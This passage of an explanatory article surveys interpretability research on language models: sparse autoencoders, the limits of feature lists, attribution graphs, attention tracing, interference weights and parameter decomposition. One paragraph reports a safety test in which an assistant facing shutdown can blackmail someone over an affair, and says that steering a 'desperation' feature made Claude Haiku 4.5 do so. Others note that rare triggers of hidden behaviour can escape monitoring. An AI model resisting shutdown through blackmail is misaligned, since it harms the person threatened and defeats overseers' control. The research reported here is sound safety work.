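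Even with features working together, the SAEs did worse than the probes, particularly in chess. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not capture all the information in the model's activations. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features had looked equally good on the usual measures, loss recovered and sparsity, but the larger ones did better on the researchers' new measures, coverage and reconstruction. However, the researchers chose the list of properties themselves, and the models may track things that are not on it.

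Researchers know every feature in artificial data because they put the features there. Korznikov and colleagues found that most SAE designs recovered under a tenth of the true features when some were much more common than others. They also ran an easier version in which all 3,200 features were equally common and each SAE was given the correct dictionary size and number of active features. Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of them, BatchTopK, found only three. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the task was possible. An SAE can therefore explain a share of the variance similar to that reported for Claude 3 Sonnet and still find almost no true features, although the tests on individual features rule out such a complete failure for Claude 3 Sonnet.

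*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features belong to families in which a specific feature can be active only when a general one is. No SAE design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, despite relatively poor reconstruction.

Another design, the matching pursuit SAE, had the opposite result. It picks one feature, subtracts its contribution and then picks the feature that best fits what is left. This lets it reduce reconstruction error by exploiting small accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. Choosing an SAE for its low reconstruction error could therefore mean choosing a worse dictionary.

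One of the benchmark's main scores also leaves out the total number of true features. It averages the similarity between matched pairs of learned and true features, so unmatched true features don't lower it. The benchmark's SAEs have only 4,096 features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that dictionaries for language models are always smaller than the number of true features. An SAE could therefore get a perfect 1.0 by exactly matching 4,096 features, a quarter of the true features.

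These tests should make SAEs look better than they would on real activations, because the test data is built as a sum of sparse directions and real activations may not be. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly finds, using theory and its own artificial data, that SAEs generally fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

### No total, and rare concepts last

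Nobody can run such a test on a real language model, because nobody knows how many features it has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the size of a dictionary, which is separate from the number of features in the network. The 12 million alive features from Claude 3 Sonnet therefore can't be expressed as a share of the total. Peng and colleagues assume that a true list of features exists, but they also treat its length as unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the crowding in their benchmark to what a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but the billion is an assumption.

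The frequency rule gives the dictionary size needed to find concepts of a certain rarity, but we can't use it to work out the total number of features without knowing how rare the model's rarest concepts are. Counting the new features that appear as dictionaries grow would not give the total either, since some of them are only finer versions of old ones.

SAEs learn rare concepts last because their training loss is an average over tokens. Learning a feature that is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, with strength *g*, reduces the average squared error by about *p* × *g*². Learning a concept with strength 1 that appears once in 10,000 tokens therefore reduces the error about 250 times as much as learning one with strength 20 that appears once in a billion. When the dictionary has limited room, the SAE learns the common concept instead of the rare one, however important the rare one is to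 the people using the model.

Templeton and colleagues found features related to some dangerous concepts that are common in text, such as deception, biological weapons and security holes in code. But a particular step in making a toxin, or a phrase that triggers hidden behaviour, might appear in very few texts or none. Even if an SAE did learn a feature for one of these, researchers might wrongly count it as dead, because the usual test is whether a feature activates on a sample of 10 million tokens. A perfect detector for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens has about a 99% chance of staying inactive on that sample.

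Researchers could train an SAE on text in which a dangerous subject is much more common than usual. A smaller dictionary might then capture that subject's features, but Templeton and colleagues could not tell how much their result depends on the SAE's training data rather than the model's, because the two were so similar. This approach would also help only with dangers that researchers had thought to include.

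## Why does a list of features not settle what a network will do?

Suppose that researchers had found every feature in a network and given each one a correct label. They would know what the network can represent, but not what it does as a result. The argument runs as follows:

1. A network's behaviour depends on which features are active and on the connections between them, meaning the weights through which features raise or lower one another and the output.
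2. A list of labelled features gives what each feature responds to, but not the connections.
3. Two networks can therefore have the same list and behave differently.

When Templeton and colleagues published their dictionary of 34 million features, they wrote that "pulling features out of superposition isn't enough" for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. Attention heads may have overlapping features of their own, and stray weights between unrelated features may make circuits hard to read. They also thought that analyzing the safety-relevant features satisfactorily would probably require understanding the circuits those features belong to.

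### Two harmless features

Take two features, *a* and *b*, each of which is either 0 or 1. Feature *a* is active when the conversation contains a password, and *b* is active when the model is writing an email. Both are harmless. Suppose that they drive an action, putting the password in the email, with strength

ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

The table compares this network with two others that each differ from it by one weight.

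| *a* | *b* | Original network | Weight from *b* changed from 1 to −1 | Weight from the ReLU to the action changed from 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the original network, turning on either feature alone does nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither affects the action. Changing the weight from *b* removes the effect of turning on both, and changing the weight after the ReLU reverses it, so that the two together suppress the action. All three networks have the same two features with the same labels, active on the same inputs.

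Ablation would reveal the effect if the researchers had an input with both features active, because removing either one would stop the action. But ablation can also miss effects. If the action's strength were *a* + *b* − ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), it would be 1 whenever at least one feature was active. Removing either feature from an input with both would then change nothing, so each would look irrelevant.

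Both patterns occur in real models. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how GPT-2 small works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving a drink. For some groups of connections, cutting one did about as much damage as cutting two, as with a logical AND. For others, cutting one did very little damage, as with an OR. The AND groups usually joined parts with different functions, while the OR groups joined parts that could stand in for each other. These parts were whole attention heads and MLPs, which are much coarser than features.

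Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, is a rough test of whether similar parts can produce different behaviour. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, fine-tuned language models on mathematical tasks they had been bad at. The heads and MLPs in each task's circuit stayed largely the same, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much. This is limited evidence, because a head can stay in the circuit while the features inside it change. Each head also has many connections, so replacing one head changes many of them.

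*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a crosscoder to compare the features of a base model and two further-trained versions. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, added many features found only in the fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, mostly kept the shared features and changed how strongly the model used them. A list of labels for the reinforcement-learning version would therefore look much like the base model's, although the two behave differently. A list that also recorded how active each feature is would show some of the change.

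### 70 trillion pairs

Each feature needs one label, but the number of pairs of features grows roughly with the square of the number of features. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features on an average token. A token with 300 active features would have 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three.

The 12 million alive features in the largest dictionary form about 7 × 10¹³ pairs. Testing them all at a million pairs per second would take more than two years, and the dictionary covers only one layer. A 10-million-token sample of ordinary text, with 44,850 pairs active on each token, would contain only about 0.6% of the pairs even if no pair appeared twice.

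### Two features for "green"

A feature's label can also fail to show what the feature does. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a language model for the colour of grass in one word and compared two active features from a cross-layer transcoder. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other did not change it. The two features looked interchangeable because they were active on the same token, came from similar middle layers, responded most strongly to code about the colour green, and directly promoted words related to green.

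The researchers then looked at which later features each one connected to, using a measure that combines the weights with how often the features are active together. Feature A connected to features for hex codes, which programmers use to specify colours. Feature B connected to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". These connections suggested that A should matter when the answer is a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting A changed the model's answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. I find this the most convincing part of the study because the connections led to a prediction that could have failed.

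To see whether the approach generalises, Goel's team collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, inhibiting one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt and inhibiting the others did not. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that changed the answer when inhibited. The error is (rank of that feature − 1) / (number of features − 1), so ranking it first scores 0 and guessing averages 0.5.

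| What Claude saw about each feature | Average error |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, guessing would put the right feature at an average rank of 3. The usual descriptions gave an error of 0.457, which corresponds to a rank of 2.8 and is barely better than guessing. Adding the connections helped modestly, lowering the error to 0.355, or a rank of 2.4. The researchers chose features that looked alike, so the results don't measure how often ordinary descriptions mislead. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

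The same problem came up in a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible has had an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Goel and colleagues had found several features related to desperation, which activated on similar texts and promoted similar words. Only one had downstream connections that suggested feeling desperate and acting on it, while the others connected to features about discussing desperation. Steering that feature upwards made the model blackmail, while steering the others had no effect. Someone with only the labels would not have known which feature to monitor. However, steering shows what a feature can cause and doesn't show that the model would activate it that strongly by itself.

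In 2024, Templeton and colleagues wrote that their analysis could mislead them if a feature's downstream effects did not match what its activations suggested. They had seen no evidence of such a mismatch at the time.

I think a defender of lists could rightly reply that feature A simply had the wrong label, and that "green in hex codes" predicts both results. But the researchers found the better label by following the connections. The study is good evidence that labels based on activating texts leave out something important, but not that A and B interact with each other.

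### The same feature in different contexts

Even a correctly labelled feature may not have a single effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. If a feature always had the same effect, these changes would point in roughly the same direction. They did this for features from three types of SAE that help the model recall which country a city is in.

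| SAE | Features tested | Features with one consistent effect |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 |

Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of the features had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. The rest had effects that were diffuse or did not fit any of the researchers' categories.

Features that help with copying or rule-following were even less consistent. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of words, and the model had to give the right label for a new example. Removing nine TopK features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94% on average. Yet only one of the first nine had effects with a simple, recognisable structure. To explain this, Hoang and colleagues give the example of a feature that helps the model copy a word. It has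 to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect depends on the other features that carry the word. Even if the label "copies an earlier word" is accurate, it is not enough to predict which word the model will produce.

All of these results come from one layer of one small model, and the criteria for a consistent effect were strict. A feature could fail them and still push the output in a broadly predictable way.

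### Does an interaction leave a feature behind?

When two features combine, the result is often another feature. In the password example, the ReLU is a unit that is active only when both *a* and *b* are. A list that covered every layer would include it, perhaps with the label "password in an email", and a researcher could spot the danger without examining pairs of features.

If the labels gave the exact strength of every feature on every input, the features in the last layer would be enough to work out the output. But such labels would also describe the connections in another form, since "active when *a* and *b* are both active" is a description of the weights. Real labels are short summaries of texts in a sample, so they don't contain that much information.

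The reply also works in some real cases. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose ablation most affected the answer, "Sacramento", were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The dictionary therefore contained features for the intermediate steps, but the researchers had to measure effects on the output to find them. The California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt and the Lakers feature the 70th, and three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. When the researchers asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the California feature had little effect. Templeton's team describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps at the layer they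 studied.

Some combinations of concepts do not get a clear feature of their own. *PolySAE* (2026) changes the SAE decoder so that pairs and triples of features can contribute jointly to the reconstruction. One learned pair, "coffee" and "star", corresponds to texts about Starbucks. Ordinary SAEs tended to activate only broad or weakly related features on such texts.

Rare combinations are the hardest case. Suppose that *a* and *b* are each active on one token in 10,000, independently of each other. Both are then active on one token in 100 million. By the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would need roughly 100 million alive features to be likely to include one for the combination. Even then, researchers might count that feature as dead. The reply is therefore weaker for behaviour that depends on an unusual coincidence than for familiar facts and phrases.

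### Which pairs can researchers ignore?

Most of the 7 × 10¹³ pairs probably never interact. In many, the two features never occur together, and in others they affect different parts of the later computation. Skipping these pairs would greatly reduce the work, but researchers can't tell from the labels which ones to skip. "Password" and "writing an email" look no more likely to interact than thousands of other plausible pairs. If only one pair in a billion mattered, there would still be about 72,000 to find. Two features that never occur together in ordinary text may also do so in a deliberately unusual prompt.

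Researchers can screen for interactions by changing an earlier feature slightly and seeing which later features respond. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this predicts the result of a large change almost perfectly in most cases. But in about 2.5% of samples, the small change suggested almost no connection even though the large change had a considerable effect. A threshold can produce this result. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0 in the password example, raising *b* to 0.1 does nothing, while raising it to 1 starts the action. Screening with small changes would therefore remove most irrelevant pairs, along with a few relevant ones.

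### How close are the effects to additive?

If the effects of features added up, researchers could measure each feature once and predict the effect of any combination. For a token with 300 active features, they would need 300 measurements and could ignore the 44,850 pairs among them.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this directly in October. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token, removed random subsets of them and scored the model's behaviour, such as how strongly it favoured the correct form of a verb. They then fitted a formula that gives each feature one fixed effect and adds up the effects of the remaining features. They used this formula to predict the scores for subsets it had not been fitted to. The share of the variation that the formula fails to explain is zero if the effects are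 perfectly additive.

| Test | Unexplained by separate effects |
|---|---|
| Six behaviours in three models, at one fairly late layer each | 1.5% to 8% |
| Earliest layers tested, in seven models | 11% to 32% |
| 16 steering features added in different combinations | 64% |

The unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. It was usually smaller in later layers, where less of the network remains for features to interact in. However, in Llama 3.1 8B it was 26% for simple copying at the last layer tested. SAE features left a smaller share unexplained than arbitrary directions covering the same part of the activation space. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, for example, the share was 2% for the features and 12% for the arbitrary directions. The features therefore simplify the model's behaviour, but not completely.

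The steering result fits the additive view much less well. Ma and colleagues took 16 published features from different layers of Llama 3.1 8B, all associated with correct answers on a difficult multiple-choice test. They added 1,024 combinations of these features and measured the model's accuracy. Adding up the features' separate effects predicted that accuracy poorly. Part of the 64% probably comes from the score itself, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips. Adding features at several layers also lets those at earlier layers change what those at later layers act on. But people who steer models often care about outcomes like accuracy.

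Two features can depend on each other completely even when an additive formula leaves little of the variation in a score unexplained. Suppose that 14 of the 16 features each add 1 to the score, while *a* and *b* together add 1 only when both are present. If each feature is kept half the time, the best additive formula leaves just 1.7% of the variation unexplained. With only *a* and *b* in the test, the figure would be 33%. The low figures in the first row of the table therefore do not rule out several pairs like the one in the password example.

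The 16 features in the main tests were already active together on ordinary prompts, so the results give little evidence about combinations that rarely occur. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the unexplained share fell in eight of nine cases. This is expected because most smooth functions are nearly linear over small enough changes.

Other evidence that seems to favour additivity is less direct. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, 88% of the relations examined between one earlier feature and one later feature were linear. This doesn't establish that effects add up, because *a* × *b* is also linear in *a* for any fixed value of *b*, yet the effect of *a* depends entirely on *b*. Chen and colleagues found that connections whose effects add up contributed more to GPT-2 small's output than AND or OR connections did. One search method found roughly equal numbers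 of all three types, while others found mostly additive ones.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablations of features in a model trained on data from biological cells. In all 20 pairs of related features tested, removing both had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, typically 74% of it. The shortfall was larger for groups of three. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but the joint effect would also be below the sum if the network needed both features to act (an AND). In the password example, removing *a*, *b* or both stops the same action, so the joint effect is half the sum. If two features were perfect backups for each other, removing either one alone would have no effect, so the joint effect would be greater than the sum. The results are clear evidence against additivity for the few groups of related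 features tested, but they don't establish the cause.

Adding a term for each pair of features improves the predictions. In the steering test, it reduced the unexplained share from 64% to 39%, and in the main tests it ranked combinations more accurately in all 18 settings. Sixteen features form 120 pairs, and Ma and colleagues could fit the terms for these from a few hundred runs of the model per prompt. Fitting every pair among 300 active features in the same way would take more than 45,000 runs for a single token.

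## How are interactions between features traced, and how far does tracing reach?

Nobody can test 70 trillion pairs of features, but only a few hundred features are active on any one token. Researchers can therefore choose one prompt and one output and work backwards to build an attribution graph. They look for the active features that raised or lowered that output, then for the earlier features that raised or lowered those, until they reach the words of the prompt.

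### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic first train a cross-layer transcoder and substitute its predictions for the outputs of all the model's MLPs. This gives a *replacement model*, built from features instead of neurons. They made one with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and one with up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

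The replacement model makes mistakes, and these build up from layer to layer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a corrected version with two changes:

- At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. These corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which have effects but no explanation.
- They freeze attention and normalisation. An attention head's pattern sets how much information it takes from each earlier token. Normalisation rescales the residual stream according to its size. The researchers fix both at the values from the original model's run.

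On that one prompt, the corrected version has exactly the same activations and output as the original model. Freezing also makes the direct effects between features linear, so that each connection in the graph, called an edge, has a simple value:

edge = *a* × *w*

Here *a* is the activation of the earlier feature and *w* is the weight of its connection to the later one. The weight is the sum of every direct route between the two, including routes through the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "say a capital" feature has activation 3 and a connection weight of 0.4. Their edges are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If an error node contributes −0.2 and there are no other inputs, the three edges sum to 3, which is the total input to "say Austin".

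Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edge weights and scale the weights entering each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the scaled weights along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 1 in 500 of the edges. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, this left 55 nodes, while keeping 95% of the influence left 236.

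People then label the remaining features and group those that play the same role. When the model had to produce the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features were active on the word "Digital", each for different contexts. The researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered. They could not automate grouping well, but it is unavoidable because one concept can be split across several features. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

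### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that make the model say some capital. Both groups then promote "say Austin". A shortcut that skips the intermediate step also contributes to the answer, so the model uses both strategies at once.

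The researchers finalized their labels and groups before testing the graph on the original model. They inhibited a group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values.

| Group inhibited | Effect on other features | What the model then says |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas falls, "say a capital" hardly changes | Capitals of other states |
| Capital | "Say a capital" falls, Texas hardly changes | (not singled out) |
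| Say a capital | "Say Austin" falls | Words that are not capitals |

They also replaced the intermediate step. They took the California features from the same question asked about Oakland, then activated them on the Dallas prompt while inhibiting the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although some needed stronger activations.

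The swap is the best evidence because the graph implied a specific new answer that inhibition alone could not produce. Some of the other checks are weaker. If an experiment inhibits one feature and measures another that it feeds directly, the result largely follows from the same fixed weights that the researchers used to draw the edge. Effects two or more steps away, and effects on the output, are a better test of the graph. The need to set the Texas features to negative values also suggests that they capture only part of the mechanism, since setting a complete set to zero should have been enough.

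### How complete are the graphs?

Without corrections, the replacement model for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones, where it was more than 80% confident. Goodfire repeated the method on GPT-2 small with about 590,000 features, and its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59%.

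Two scores measure how much of a particular graph runs through features and how much through error nodes. The *completeness* score is the share of the inputs to its nodes that do not come from errors, with more influential nodes counting for more. The *replacement* score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the words of the prompt without starting at an error node. For one example prompt, whose answer was "telephone", *Circuit Tracing* gives these scores before pruning:

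| Features used | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement score is lower because the unexplained share of the input compounds along a path. If features explain 80% of the input at each step, they explain 64% of a two-step path and 33% of a five-step one. Cross-layer features do better mainly because they shorten the paths. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. The shorter graph may leave out real steps. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this.

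A graph could score 1.0 on both measures and still describe the wrong mechanism, because the corrected version only has to match the original model when nothing is changed. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect, which makes the graphs a good source of hypotheses. When they made the same change in the corrected version and the original model, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger dictionaries did not bring the responses closer and were slightly worse by some measures, even though they reconstruct activations better.

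Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful cases, they say, reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas and Austin example therefore shows that the model can reason in two steps, but most of its answers may be harder to trace.

Tracing can also fail where safety researchers most need an explanation. In one test, the user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had probably seen little text spelled this way.

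The graphs also show only active features, while an answer can depend on a feature that stayed off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that requires knowing roughly what to look for.

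Goodfire's replication compared the graphs with a mechanism already known from other methods. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to predict a later year, and earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire used the graph to find features that respond to larger numbers in a sequence. But the most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers in general, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature was active only for starting years whose last two digits were between 06 and 14, which suggests that other features play the same role for other years and that a graph for a single prompt would miss them.

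### Why does attention look where it does?

Freezing attention patterns also means the graph can't explain how they arose. For example, when a prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and its second sentence breaks off after the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku adds "Sally". The original graph showed that this output came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word instead of another.

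An attention head has two parts, which Anthropic calls the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit sets where the head looks, and the OV circuit sets what information it moves. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to the QK circuit. A head's attention score for two tokens multiplies a vector from one by a vector from the other. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

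score = Σ *q*ᵢ*k*ⱼ (**d**ᵢ · **Wd**ⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here *q*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i* on the attending token (the query), and *k*ⱼ is the activation of feature *j* on the token it may attend to (the key). The **d** vectors are the features' directions, and **W** is the head's matrix. If each token has 100 active features, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of tokens, so researchers sort the feature pairs by size and examine the largest.

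For "Aunt Sally", the largest pairs showed two stages. At the first "Sally", heads with first-name features attended to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." and copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the input to these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

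The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected it to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The features on the word "banana" differed slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the answers. The answers depended on which attention heads carried information from those features. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. The first set activated features for plausible properties, and the second activated features for statements that clash. Turning "yellow" down and "red" up in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

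This is direct evidence that two features can matter through an interaction that could not be found from their labels alone. The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so they are not specific to bananas, but the researchers do not yet know how many kinds of property the heads can check.

The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially over several layers, so Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer to break the routes into single steps. With this method, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt in question. Each head also divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens according to their scores. Explaining why a head attended to one token may therefore require explaining why it did not attend to the others, which still takes manual inspection.

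Work in 2026 has studied attention without starting from a dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small sets of directions in which queries and keys match. It finds some for categories of meaning and others for binding, which is how a model keeps track of which items in a text belong together. The method also gives the part of each attention score that the known directions don't explain. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that shows how an attention head behaves across a whole dataset, since the head may have several roles and a single prompt may show only one.

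### Connections that hold for every prompt

A graph explains one output on one prompt, so even many graphs would not show that a feature *never* triggers an action. To show that, researchers would need connections that hold in general. Transcoders provide one candidate, the *virtual weight*, which is a dot product that links two features and is the same for every input.

Most virtual weights are hard to interpret. Features in superposition have overlapping directions, so almost every feature has some connection to almost every other. Connections that exist only because of this overlap, and do nothing useful, are called interference weights. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games led to unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider interference a central obstacle to understanding a model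 beyond single examples. Avoiding it was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

One remedy is to give more weight to features that are active together. Ameisen and colleagues call their measure target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = *V* × average of (*a*ₛ × *a*ₜ) / average of *a*ₜ

Here *V* is the virtual weight, and *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ are the activations of the earlier and later features. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, weighted toward moments when the later feature is strongly active. The table shows three invented connections into one feature.

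| Connection | Virtual weight | Average strength of the earlier feature | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated feature, never active at the same time | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| From a related feature, often active at the same time | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| From a feature that always switches the later one off | −3 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes the first connection and promotes the second. For the game feature, this filtered out many unrelated concepts, and Anthropic later used TWERA to tell apart the two "green" features. But TWERA also removes the third connection. This is a serious limitation because it means TWERA can't distinguish successful inhibition from no relation. It would also miss a dangerous pair of features that never occurs together in the sample.

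Connections between features are also easier to interpret when the subject is restricted. Most connections made sense among the roughly 2,900 features that are prominent when the 18-layer model adds two-digit numbers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds features for sums ending in 5. However, arithmetic is unusually easy to study because researchers can test every feature on all 10,000 problems.

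*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) demonstrated individual interference weights, previously shown only in toy models, in a trained transformer. In the paper's one-layer model, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. A faulty dictionary cannot explain the connection, because it runs directly from a token to the output. The example is also consistent with superposition in the residual stream, even if MLP neurons turn out to be monosemantic.

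They then tried to remove such connections throughout the model. Its 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. They estimated how much each weight changes the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining 15% still came to about 50 million weights, or 17 for every parameter in the original model.

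Removing interference is necessary for reading a whole model, but better filtering alone is unlikely to be enough, because many of the virtual weights do useful work. In a random sample, 48% of the weights lowered the loss on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 99% of the total benefit would take 13.6% of the weights, and keeping 90% would take 2.4%, or about 8 million. They suspect that the same computation would need far fewer connections if researchers described it with better units than tokens and transcoder features.

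### Splitting up the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for such units in the model's weights instead of its activations. A transcoder only imitates the model, and it may reach the same result by different means. Parameter decomposition avoids this risk by dividing the original weights into parts that add up to them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

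**W** ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + **u**₃**v**₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction, **v**, and writes to one direction, **u**. A small correction makes the parts sum exactly to the matrix. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition. The parts are trained so that, for each input, as many as possible can be removed without changing the output.

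Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay intact when *any* combination of unused parts is removed. Removing every apparently unused part at once would be a weaker test, because the parts' effects can cancel. Suppose that on some prompt one part adds 5 to the score of a word and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the weaker test would count both as unnecessary, but removing only one would shift the score by 5. During training, the researchers search for the combinations that do the most damage, whereas the previous version of the method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tried combinations at random. They report in a post presenting *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the stricter search mattered for finding the parts a computation really used, and that this casts some doubt on circuits found by other methods.

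They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. According to Goodfire, where several of them work, the method decomposed the model's 24 weight matrices into only about 10,000 parts. These parts were about as interpretable as transcoder features, showed less feature splitting, and gave a better balance between sparsity and accuracy. The parts also described attention, which transcoders leave out. Many of the attention parts spread over several heads. For example, one part on the query side and one on the key side together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Examining one head at a time would reveal only a piece of this detector.

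The researchers also built attribution graphs from the parts and used their understanding of the weights to manually edit how the model predicts emotions. This is a demanding test of that understanding because the edit changes the model itself, not just its activations on one run.

The main limitation so far is size, since Qwen3-32B has almost 500 times as many parameters as the model tested. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, had used the earlier method on GPT-2 small and found parts for concepts such as golf and basketball. But Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this work covered a single layer and did not test the worst combinations of removals. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also expects trouble with circuits that are active on every token, because the method separates parts by when the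 model needs them. Turner and colleagues expect interference to persist despite the change of units, with similar unwanted connections between the parts, which still interact through the same crowded residual stream.

### Training models with fewer connections

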